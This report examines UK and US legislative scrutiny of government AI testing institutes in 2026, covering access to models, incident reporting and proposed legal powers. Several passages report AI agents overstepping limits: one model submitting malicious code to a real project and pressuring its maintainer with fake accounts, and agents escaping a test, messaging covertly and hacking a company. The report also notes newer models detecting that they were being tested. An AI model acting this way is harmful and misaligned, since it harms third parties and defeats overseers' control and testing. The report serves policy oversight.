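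Narayan also mentioned an "alignment fund" shared with partner countries (Q102), but did not give its size. A written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure of up to £27 million for the institute's Alignment Project, which would fund research into making AI systems work towards people's goals without harmful behaviour. The same answer commits the government to legislating where there is evidence of "serious gaps". When Onwurah asked Narayan whether anybody had finished a review of the gaps in AI regulation (Q103), he said he had not seen one covering AI as a whole and could speak only for areas within his own department, chiefly online safety. Without such a review, it is difficult to see how ministers would find the evidence they say they are waiting for.

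### Kendall and Mian before the Lords

Six days later, on 3 March, Kendall and Mian appeared before the Lords Science and Technology Committee with the science minister, Lord Vallance. The committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) shows that peers reached AI governance only at the end, when Kendall was due to leave.

Lord Stern asked about preventing harm from AI and steering it to useful purposes (Q19). Kendall praised the previous government for founding the institute, said she was "hugely impressed" by its work with companies, and compared it to NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the NHS. She meant that both were British inventions from which other countries could learn. But nobody has to act on the institute's findings, whereas the NHS has to act on NICE's approval of a drug.

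Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked what the institute could do if it found "something that is really dangerous" (Q20), and recalled earlier talk of putting it on a statutory footing. Mian replied that the government relied on collaboration with the developers, before and after release, and that this had been "very successful so far". He said companies had responded well to the institute's feedback and had strengthened their models' guardrails. He added that much of the discussion had to be private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive material. Kendall turned to chatbots and children, an area in which she did plan to legislate. When Jones asked whether the plan was to go case by case, with no overall statutory responsibility, Kendall agreed.

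Neither of them named a way to stop a dangerous model whose developer would not cooperate. Mian gave no example of what companies do with the institute's feedback, so peers could not check his account, though it may well be accurate. He said the institute's latest report on trends in frontier AI had found that models were improving rapidly at cyber tasks, which can help defenders as well as attackers, but he gave no figures. He dated the report to "a couple of weeks ago". If he meant the one that Onwurah had cited to Narayan, it was at least two months old.

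In 2023, when the institute was only days old, Clifford described one of its experiments to MPs. By 2026 a witness could draw on far more published work from the institute, but peers at this session heard no test scores and no names of models whose safeguards had improved.

### Maynard's six questions

The most searching exchange came on 8 July 2026, a few hours after Kendall and Mian had finished testifying to the science committee. Three ministers, including Narayan, appeared before the Commons Business and Trade Committee for the last panel of an inquiry into AI and work. In the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Charlie Maynard asks six questions in a row about the institute and the risks it studies (Q216–221).

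He began by saying that the institute had no authority to make companies hand over their models and was "therefore" not testing any of them. Narayan corrected him, saying that the UK was the only country outside the United States with access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law. Maynard asked whether that meant all the models or some (Q217). Narayan replied that it meant all the core frontier models of recent generations, though he could not speak for the first ones.

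Maynard then asked about particular models (Q218). He said the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a "compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models. He said its evaluations were in the companies' safety cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model, and offered to send the committee more detail.

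The two men were partly addressing different questions. The institute could have evaluated all these models but run out of time on two of them, or missed the final version of a third. If Maynard had the details right, Narayan's "all" was true of the number of models tested but did not cover how thoroughly the institute tested them. Narayan later assured the committee that the institute got "a first look at the models well before deployment" (Q220), but he did not say how many days it had with any of them. That figure would have largely settled the argument, and the institute's director would presumably have known it.

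Some of Narayan's other claims are unclear. He made an exception for the United States when describing the UK's access, but three questions later he called the UK institute "the only lab in the world" to have evaluated models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks (Q219). The US institute also tests for the first three. He may have meant that only the UK institute had tested for loss of control as well, but he did not say so.

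Maynard also quoted a government report on possible futures for AI, which had warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan considered that scenario improbable but serious enough to plan for. He said the institute contributed to the response by studying how people might lose control of AI systems, helping companies strengthen their safeguards, and passing what it learned to the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre.

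He argued that anyone proposing a legal duty on companies should show that it would get Britain more access than it already had. Britain had obtained its access by building a team good enough that companies wanted to work with it, even though none of the three companies was incorporated in the UK or trained its models there. He did not rule out legislation, but he added that a British law could not reach the increasingly capable open models coming out of China, so the country had to become more resilient whatever it did about testing.

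The point about China is a good reason to prepare for attacks, but it does not count against testing American models properly. The argument from success is stronger, but it holds only while companies continue to cooperate, and Clifford had already told MPs that companies did not have to. Narayan himself called access to models "very tenuous" (Q218), whereas in February it had been described as "unparalleled". When Maynard suggested to him that the institute could not keep a model off the market, he answered, "We cannot stop those models" (Q221). This was the plainest answer any minister gave in the five sessions to the question Jones had asked in March.

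The arrangement looked weaker within three months. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. MPs could no longer rely on what Narayan had told them in July about access to every core model. A law would not necessarily have worked better, since an American company might respond to a legal duty by releasing its model everywhere except Britain.

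### The Business Committee asks to meet the institute

The Business and Trade Committee had opened its inquiry in April by hearing from two academics, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, who had both given evidence to the Lords in 2023. In July it also asked to meet the institute. The exact date of the request is not public, but the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, later said it was made "almost two months" before 7 September, which would be close to the day of Maynard's questions.

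According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the request went unconfirmed until the first week of September. The institute then proposed a date in the autumn recess for party conferences, when members would be away. On 7 September Byrne wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the meeting was "central" to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry, and that this was not how he expected public institutions to work with Parliament. He asked for a date in a sitting week and an answer by 15 September.

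Byrne copied the letter to Narayan. That was sensible, because the minister chooses the witness and de Zoete may not have caused the delay.

The institute has made no known public reply, so its response has to be pieced together from the account of its critic, Byrne. By that account, the institute did not refuse, but answered late and offered a date that did not suit. Both could have innocent explanations. Parliament does not normally sit in August, and somebody at the institute may have failed to check the parliamentary calendar. The government was also reorganising itself under a new Prime Minister, and by September Narayan was working from the Cabinet Office and a newly merged business and science department. A less innocent possibility is that officials preferred to keep staff away from MPs while the institute depended on companies' goodwill. That autumn, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI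 Security Institute*, described this position as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Nobody involved has given any of these as the reason.

Another part of government, the National Cyber Security Centre, replied to MPs more quickly that summer. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), about frontier AI models, is dated 25 June. The centre's reply, listed as the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026), is dated 16 July, three weeks later. The institute took more than twice as long just to suggest a day for meeting a group of MPs, although a meeting takes more arranging than a letter.

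Byrne asked to "meet with" the institute and did not specify a public session, so the committee may at first have wanted a private briefing. Institute staff could have briefed other committees privately, or helped write the department's evidence to the human rights committee, from which Chakrabarti quoted. Neither kind of help would appear in a transcript, so members may have learned more from the institute than the public record suggests.

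The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee certainly wanted a public hearing by 22 September, when it published *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). In the notice, the committee invited the four companies to a session on AI security on 13 October and announced that it had invited the institute too. It also listed questions that members might ask, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require it. Maynard had asked Narayan much the same question in July.

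Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne the next day, in reply to a separate letter about AI regulation. He welcomed the plan for a hearing and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not mention the institute, the meeting it had failed to arrange, or the companies' reported refusals. The institute did attend on 13 October, on the last panel of the day alongside senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

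## What did the UK institute's director tell MPs in October 2026, and how did their report use it?

Henry de Zoete testified to the Business Committee on 13 October 2026. This is the only known testimony by a serving leader of the UK institute since it was renamed, and almost none of it is on the public record. The committee promised a transcript "shortly", but none has been found, and the committee's account of the session attributes no statement to him. The best sources on his position are a paper the institute published the day before he testified, ministers' statements to Parliament that autumn, and the report MPs published five weeks after the session.

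In that report, MPs praised the institute's work and concluded that the voluntary arrangements it relied on were not enough. Much of the case for that conclusion was public before de Zoete testified.

### Three panels in one afternoon

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses, at two, three and four o'clock. The first was made up of researchers and critics of the AI companies: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress; Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher; Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards; and Geoffrey Irving of an organisation called Resolution. The second had witnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The third had de Zoete; Cat Little, permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the newly merged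 business and science department.

The committee drew up that list before the session. Its notice from the day after confirms that the institute appeared on the final panel but does not name the witness. Nothing suggests that anyone replaced de Zoete.

According to the same notice, members put the critics' evidence to the companies and asked them how they worked with the institute. De Zoete spoke last, so he could correct either group, though he had to share an hour with two other officials if the session ran to time. Three of the four company witnesses had "policy" in their job titles, so he was probably the person in the room best placed to say how the tests of those companies' models had gone.

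Sitting with Little and Jones also let the director leave awkward questions about new legislation to them. In his comment on the session, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said "senior officials" had admitted that ministers had not yet decided what to do or when. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used almost the same phrase, "senior Government officials", for the people sitting beside the institute, so the admission probably came from Little or Jones. It was not much of a revelation, since Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had written to Byrne three weeks earlier that every option was still open.

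Byrne's other two headlines were the "whistleblower warnings" of the first panel and "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be. He was launching an inquiry into new rules, so he picked the evidence that showed a need for them. A careful account of test methods from de Zoete would not have appeared in a comment like that, even if members found it useful.

No available account quotes Irving or de Zoete, and the transcript is missing. Irving's evidence would make the most interesting comparison because, as a former official, he no longer had to speak for a minister. Any disagreement between the two about what the institute needs would be the part of the transcript most worth reading. Irving is better known as the institute's former chief scientist, but the committee listed only his job at the time, and its notice described the first panel as former employees of OpenAI and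 Anthropic.

### The institute's position on the eve of the hearing

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute set out its view of the risks of AI in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most capable systems, and that some risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself".

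That statement is significant coming from this institute, which is known for testing models shortly before their release. Such tests come too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it inside the company. The institute's remedy was to work with developers on technical practices that might later become formal standards. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

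The institute may have had several reasons for using that last phrase. It has no legal power to mandate anything, and by constitutional practice it cannot campaign for powers that ministers have not asked Parliament to grant. It may also have wanted to reassure companies whose cooperation it needed. Whichever reason mattered most, de Zoete would probably not have told MPs the opposite a day later.

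By December, Anthropic was publicly asking for more legislation than the institute was. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to Byrne, mentioned that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A company that is ahead has some commercial reason to favour a speed limit, so the proposal is not purely public-spirited. Still, it is odd that MPs could get a clearer view on legislation from Anthropic than from the public body that tests its models.

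Members already had some written findings from the institute on what the models can do. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the House on 7 September about test results the institute had published in May. Since late 2024, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months, roughly a fivefold increase each year, and most recent models were well above that trend. Peers did not get a figure like this from Liz Kendall and Emran Mian in March. The doubling rate describes a trend across many models, however, so an MP cannot use it to tell whether one particular model is safe to release.

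In a House of Commons Library briefing on AI safety published just before the hearing, Rough warned members that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. De Zoete could have helped by saying which of those disagreements the institute's tests had narrowed.

### The July test that went wrong

Narayan told the House that over the summer AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". He listed incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, including an accident of the institute's own. In each case, people had set an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction.

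*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) described a July test at the institute in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often called such an attack harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The original test had run with internet access on and the model's cyber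 safeguards off.

A tester has good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, since the test is meant to show what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Leaving the model connected to the internet at the same time is harder to defend. A committee might fairly have asked de Zoete who approved this, when the institute told ministers, and what has changed since.

The institute's finding that a model will attack strangers to finish a task is valuable, and the institute published an account of how it learned this. But the incident complicates its standing, because MPs were considering whether companies should have to contain their models and report any that escape, and the government's own testers had just failed to contain one. Any duty to report incidents would presumably have to cover the institute too.

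The first letter from MPs about that summer's incidents was the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September. In it, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents, whether Narayan thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, but she did not ask about the institute's test.

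According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI told the committee on 13 October that more cases of AI systems going beyond their limits might come to light. "I cannot assure the committee," its witness said. The answer was honest, but rather damaging to the case for voluntary reporting. The institute hears about incidents only when a company decides to tell it, so if OpenAI does not know how many it has had, the institute does not know either.

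### Who decides which models the institute sees

The institute's access to models had come into dispute three weeks before the hearing. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Within days there were reports that the institute would not be testing them. Kelly relayed an explanation from Politico's unnamed sources that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

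If the reports are right, the companies may have been willing to share and their own government held them back. British MPs had been discussing since 2023 what the companies would choose to do. Matt Clifford's warning to MPs that year and Charlie Maynard's questions in July 2026 were both about this, but neither man had asked what would happen if Washington made the choice.

The American official's remark is also hard to reconcile with Narayan's statement in July that the institute had access to all the core frontier models and saw them "well before deployment". Both could be true if American reviews used to finish early enough to leave time for a British one. In that case, the institute's access had always depended on how quickly the American government worked, and no minister had told MPs this.

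Once a model is public, the institute can use it like any other customer, but by then any weakness it finds is already available to people who might exploit it. The public version also has its safeguards on, so testers cannot easily measure what the model can do without them. Although much went wrong with the July test, no ordinary customer could have run a test of that kind.

A legal right of access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House in September, or at least to ask for a quicker review. It might equally have left them with conflicting demands from two governments, and an American company would probably obey its own. The episode shows that goodwill is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that a British statute would be enough. The argument for legislation is strongest where no foreign government is involved and a company finds the institute's questions inconvenient.

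Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), two commentators writing in a personal capacity, drew a different lesson in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a day before the committee reported. They thought the institute had been highly effective. It had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and ten other countries had set up similar bodies. But they thought its way of working, which centres on early access to the best models, was under threat, and they wanted it to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading companies. That looks sensible as a precaution against losing early access, but it would not replace that access, because ministers have relied on early testing whenever MPs have asked how Britain would spot a dangerous model.

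In her September letter, Onwurah complained that Clifford had a conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Clifford could also explain the original bargain, having helped to prepare the 2023 summit, but he now worked for one of the companies that had made promises there.

The government's public position barely changed. On 3 December, a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, answered a written question that mentioned Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). He said that the institute was on good terms with Anthropic and other developers, and was still testing the leading models before their release. That may be true in general, but he did not mention the September models, and his answer does not show whether or when the institute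 got them. De Zoete could have told MPs on 13 October. The transcript would show whether he did, which is probably the most important thing to learn from it.

### What MPs thought was missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Members had agreed the report by 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, which is very quick for a select committee. They called the institute's work "invaluable", listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and recommended how to close each. Four of the ten concern work that the institute already tries to do without legal powers.

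The committee complained that Britain has no statutory power to obtain access to models. Voluntary cooperation, it wrote, "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Clifford could have made the same point in 2023, but MPs now had a real case in which access had failed.

Independent verification is a separate problem, because a tester can have access to a model and still be unable to check what its developer says about it. For example, a few days of testing a finished model cannot confirm a company's claim that its staff watched every training run, and may not be enough to confirm that a safeguard stops nearly all attempts at misuse. Narayan had assured Maynard in July that the institute's evaluations appeared in the companies' own safety documents, but that means each company publishes the institute's findings about its own models.

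The gap that had become most obvious over the summer was in incident reporting. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system has no general duty to tell the institute. It may have duties under other laws, for instance if personal data leaks, but those laws were not written for this sort of accident. MPs wanted reporting to be mandatory.

The committee also discussed the power to restrict or halt a release. Narayan had admitted to Maynard in July that the government could not stop a model. The committee said this would matter when "public and company safety assessments differ". Under the present arrangements, if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company does not, the company decides whether to release it.

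The committee also found that the UK had no definition of acceptable harm and no thresholds for risk, a gap that affects all the others on the list. A score on a cyber test cannot trigger action unless somebody has decided in advance which score is too high. Peers had made a similar complaint in February 2024, writing that nobody had agreed on the warning signs of a catastrophe. After nearly three years of testing, Britain had many more measurements but still no official level at which one should lead to action.

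MPs also wanted controls on how developers train and use models internally, before any release. Their report comes closest here to the institute's paper of 12 October, which described risks emerging during development. To address these risks, the institute proposed best practice that companies would help to write, whereas the contents page of the MPs' report refers to "enforceable containment".

The committee acknowledged that British law could not reach everything, since most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". It was particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control afterwards. Ian Hogarth had told the Lords in 2023 that open models cannot be recalled, and MPs now listed irreversible release as a separate gap. In July, Narayan had cited the Chinese models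 as a reason for caution about a British law, but the committee concluded from the same facts that Britain needed both a law and an international agreement. On the day of the report, it also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hoped Britain could promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

### Should the institute hold the new powers?

The committee's summary does not name the body that should hold the government's new legal powers over AI developers. The institute would be the obvious choice because it has the staff and the experience, but the summary states that the institute "is not a regulator" and gives the main reasons for keeping its work separate from regulation.

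One is that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation and on recruiting talented people, and the committee wanted to protect both. Engineers at a company will tell a friendly tester about a weakness they have not yet fixed, but they would be much more careful with somebody who could fine their employer or block the product. Researchers who join the institute to study frontier models may also not want to spend their time on licences and appeals.

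The committee also thought that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and that research institutions should inform those decisions. A test can show that a model makes some type of cyber-attack easier, but not how much easier is too much, because that depends on what people would gain from the model and how much risk they are willing to bear.

The July incident raises an argument not in the summary. If the institute had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself. British aviation avoids this problem by having one body investigate accidents and another regulate airlines.

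Separation would not fully protect the institute's relationships with companies, though. A new regulator would have few experts of its own and would need the institute's results to act. Companies would soon realise that whatever they showed the institute might reach the regulator, and they would become guarded with both. Parliament could limit what the institute passes on, but every limit would leave the regulator knowing less. MPs would have to decide how much candour they were prepared to lose to keep the regulator informed, and it would have been useful to hear de Zoete's opinion on that in public.

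### Whose evidence is in the footnotes?

Several footnotes in the select committee's report give question numbers without naming a session, so it is harder than usual to see which witness persuaded the committee. The committee cited Q195–199 for its statement that AI could bring significant benefits to the UK, and Q6–7, Q13, Q16 and Q23 for its central warning that frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks".

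Those numbers might refer to the hearing on 13 October or to the committee's earlier inquiry into AI and work, which numbered its questions in one sequence across all its sessions. Two academics, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, opened that inquiry in April, and the Business and Trade Committee numbered the questions in the ministers' July session from Q195 to Q237.

On either reading of the question numbers, the committee seems to have relied on researchers outside government for the warning and on people inside government for the benefits. If the numbers refer to the October hearing, Q6 to Q23 would fall early in the afternoon, while the critics were speaking, and Q195 to Q199 would probably fall near the end, while de Zoete and the other officials were speaking. If they refer to the earlier inquiry, the warning most likely comes from Lawrence and Hall, and the benefits come from Narayan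 and his fellow ministers. De Zoete may therefore be one of the witnesses cited in the footnote on benefits, but he is very unlikely to be one of those cited for the warning.

On the threat from terrorists and other hostile users, the committee named Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, as its source in the text of its report. McCallum had spoken about the threat in a speech at MI5's headquarters on the day of the hearing, rather than in evidence to the committee. In the speech, he announced a new centre to assess threats from AI. Constantin reported that the centre would draw on experts from the institute and other bodies, so the institute's knowledge may have reached the report through McCallum's speech.

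Counting how often the rest of the report relies on de Zoete, compared with the other officials, the companies and the critics, would require a transcript that names the speaker beside each number. A single proposal can still be traced back through the public documents, and mandatory incident reporting is the best candidate because its path is documented.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it added |
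|---|---|---|
| 4 September | House of Commons | Onwurah asks the minister which reporting rules exist and whether they are adequate |
| 7 September | Narayan | The minister confirms incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute |
| 22 September | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | MPs plan to ask companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting |
| 13 October | Constantin | OpenAI tells MPs that more incidents may come to light |
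| 14 October | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | MPs say they will examine how companies report incidents |
| 18 November | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | MPs list the absence of mandatory reporting as one of ten gaps |

The committee had the idea of requiring companies to report incidents at least three weeks before it heard any witness on the subject. Its notice of 22 September listed the events that a company might have to report: deceptive behaviour, the circumvention of safeguards, unauthorised replication, and signs that human control was failing. The hearing probably strengthened the case for the proposal. Until then, a company could argue that it already disclosed serious incidents voluntarily, as several had done over the summer. That argument became much weaker once a company told MPs that it could not rule out other incidents.

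De Zoete's testimony does not visibly appear in this trail. The institute contributed by publishing an account of its own incident, which the minister used as one of the three examples he gave the House. It would have published that account even if its director had never appeared before a committee.

The same is true of access, because members had been asking about compulsory testing since the summer. De Zoete might have changed the details of what MPs recommended, for example by explaining how long a proper test takes. There is no evidence that MPs needed persuading on the principle of compulsory testing, or that he changed their minds about it.

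### After the report

The government had not published a response to the report by early December. Under the usual two-month target, one is due around 18 January 2027. Elmore answered the written question two weeks after the report, but his answer was not a reply to it and did not mention any of the ten gaps. He said the Prime Minister had called for international agreement on "four key guardrails" and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20. He also said the institute would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before a G20 meeting in Miami.

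Those standards follow from the plan the institute set out on 12 October. They could be useful, and they suit a country that hosts few of the leading developers. But nobody has to follow a technical standard until a law, a contract or a customer requires it. If ministers offer the standards as their answer to the committee, they will have accepted its account of the dangers without addressing its main point, about legal powers.

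The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, may give MPs an earlier chance to act. The committee has said it will compare the bill's protections with the evidence it hears, including on safety testing and incident reporting. It has also promised to keep its inquiry open, track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions, so de Zoete may well be invited back.

Byrne tested one of the ten gaps himself without waiting for the government. Anthropic had given internal data to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.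 The published version of its findings had passages blacked out, and on 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for the complete text.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White said the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to move faster. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", which is close to the committee's own complaint about independent verification. The reason for refusing has some merit, since a committee worried about the speed of AI development should not want to help rival companies speed up.

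However, it does not explain why MPs could not read the text in private. Byrne (2026) made that point the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. Three months earlier, he had written to de Zoete in much the same tone just to arrange a meeting.

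## Who has told Congress about the US institute's work, and has it shaped bills?

Congress has heard about CAISI mainly from Michael Kratsios, who advises the President on science and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He answered questions about the centre at two House hearings, in January and July 2026. No serving head of the US institute, under any of its names, is known to have testified. In June the House Science Committee nevertheless approved a bill to write the centre into law. The bill's sponsor had announced that plan before Kratsios first answered questions about the centre.

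### Kelly, Fall and Raman

Elizabeth Kelly directed the institute from February 2024 to February 2025. She did speak publicly about its work, for example at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in July 2024. Unlike Congress, a think tank does not set the institute's budget and cannot put follow-up questions to an agency for an official record. Members of Congress could have used her evidence that year, because a bipartisan House task force was preparing a long report on AI policy, published in December.

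One web search and two news searches found no testimony by Kelly or any later head while in the job. The searches did not check every committee's witness lists, so they could have missed an appearance, especially by somebody below the director. They also did not establish who testified on 1 December 2026 at a House subcommittee hearing on how AI is improving American lives, which the House Science Committee announced in *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). The searches did not cover the NIST directors who served before 2026. Those directors' hearings are the most likely place to find an earlier description of the institute, since they answered to Congress for the whole agency.

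Chris Fall took the job in April 2026 and had only about three months in which to testify, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The committee voted on his centre's future during that time. Committees do not normally question witnesses when they vote on a bill, so his absence that day means little. But members are not known to have asked him at any earlier hearing what the law should contain.

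Arvind Raman, who became acting head of CAISI in July when Fall left, had at least appeared before senators. He did so on 5 March 2026 as the nominee to run NIST, before he worked there. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026), Raman thought it "vitally important" for the United States to lead in setting global standards, so that American values shape how AI develops. As a nominee, he could say what he intended to do but had no test results to report, and the senators had no reason to treat him as the future head of CAISI.

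Companies, industry bodies and outside experts supplied the technical evidence at a House hearing on AI security on 4 June 2026. A company's witness may know more about a model than anyone in government, but the company is also selling it. Outside experts are more independent, though they seldom get to test a model before its release.

### What Kratsios said in January

Kratsios was already a familiar witness on AI. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-284* records his September 2025 testimony to a subcommittee on science and manufacturing about the AI Action Plan, the strategy the White House had published that July. On 14 January 2026 he discussed the plan with the House research and technology subcommittee, which Representative Jay Obernolte chaired. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) provides a transcript.

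In his opening statement, Obernolte called CAISI a critical hub for technical expertise on AI within the government, and said a forthcoming bill, the Great American AI Act, would formalize it. In his questions, he gave two reasons for supporting the centre. He said its tests could give existing regulators a shared "toolbox", so that each would not have to invent its own. He also thought it unhealthy for each new president to start another agency to do a long-term job, given that the Biden administration had the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration had CAISI, with many of the same functions.

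He then asked Kratsios whether Congress needed to pass a law. Kratsios called CAISI a very important part of the AI agenda and praised the decision to turn a safety institute into one for standards and innovation. He said it should concentrate on standards, which NIST was good at. He did not say whether a law was needed, and Obernolte moved on to the next member.

Representative Sarah McBride asked Kratsios about a bill she had written with Obernolte to standardise the documents in which developers describe how they have evaluated a model. She compared these documents to nutrition labels. Kratsios said such ideas were worth looking at, but that there was an "unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He argued that most businesses would use smaller models adapted to a particular purpose, such as finance or farming, and trained on data that had not been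 used to train the big models. He therefore thought NIST would do the most good by developing a science of measurement that any of those businesses could apply to its own system.

That is a reasonable account of where most companies will need help, but it is less convincing as a reason to do less frontier testing, because the abilities that worry security officials tend to appear first in the most capable models. A bank that checks its chatbot's loan advice will not discover that the underlying model can break into computer networks. Kratsios, one of the architects of the Action Plan, was also playing down frontier evaluations just after Obernolte had reminded the room that the plan gives CAISI that job as well as developing standards.

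CAISI could not do much of both on a budget of about $10 million, so the committee had good reason to ask how it divided its staff between them, but nobody did. Kratsios might not have known the answer, since he ran a White House office and not the centre.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam said NIST had fired more than 400 people and asked Kratsios why. Kratsios was not familiar with the dismissals and did not want to speak for the Commerce Secretary. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had already warned that budget cuts would hinder NIST's work on AI. Someone from NIST could presumably have told them how many of the people who left had worked on AI and what work the agency had stopped as a result.

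Subramanyam also asked what the government should do about the risks of AI. Kratsios said NIST and CAISI had a very important role in developing advanced ways to measure models, so that people could trust the systems they used. When George Whitesides raised recursive self-improvement, Kratsios said he wanted the government to fund research on it, but thought that regulating "hypothetical harms" nobody had demonstrated could do more harm than good.

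Whether a harm is hypothetical depends partly on facts that CAISI exists to find out. Members had only the opinion of a presidential adviser, who cited no test to support it. Don Beyer, the last to speak, warned that theoretical harms could later become real.

### The money question in July

Kratsios returned on 22 July for a full committee hearing on the President's science budget. The staff briefing paper for members, the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), lists him as the only witness, although it also includes NIST's research priorities as a topic for members' questions.

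The choice of witness looked odd because Raman, who was running both NIST and CAISI after Fall's resignation, did not testify when the committee discussed their budgets. News of the resignation had come out only two days earlier, though, and the staff had probably chosen their witness before then, since the paper cites web pages they had checked in early July.

Obernolte asked whether CAISI had enough money. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), Kratsios replied that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can test advanced models earn far more in the private sector, and that the government needed to attract them for "tours of duty". Obernolte estimated that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year".

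This was the clearest support for more funding that Kratsios is known to have given Congress, but it did not commit the administration to anything new. The President's 2027 budget already included a request for an extra $16 million for CAISI. According to the staff paper, $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, including the national security threats they pose, and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request also included 34 new posts for NIST's AI work as a whole.

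| Amount a year | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's funding in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026 |
| $20 million | The amount in the House bill for each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of what the centre needs |

The House bill therefore authorises less money for CAISI in 2027 than the President had asked for. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, so CAISI may not receive exactly $20 million. Still, the figure is strange because the committee's leading members all thought the centre needed more.

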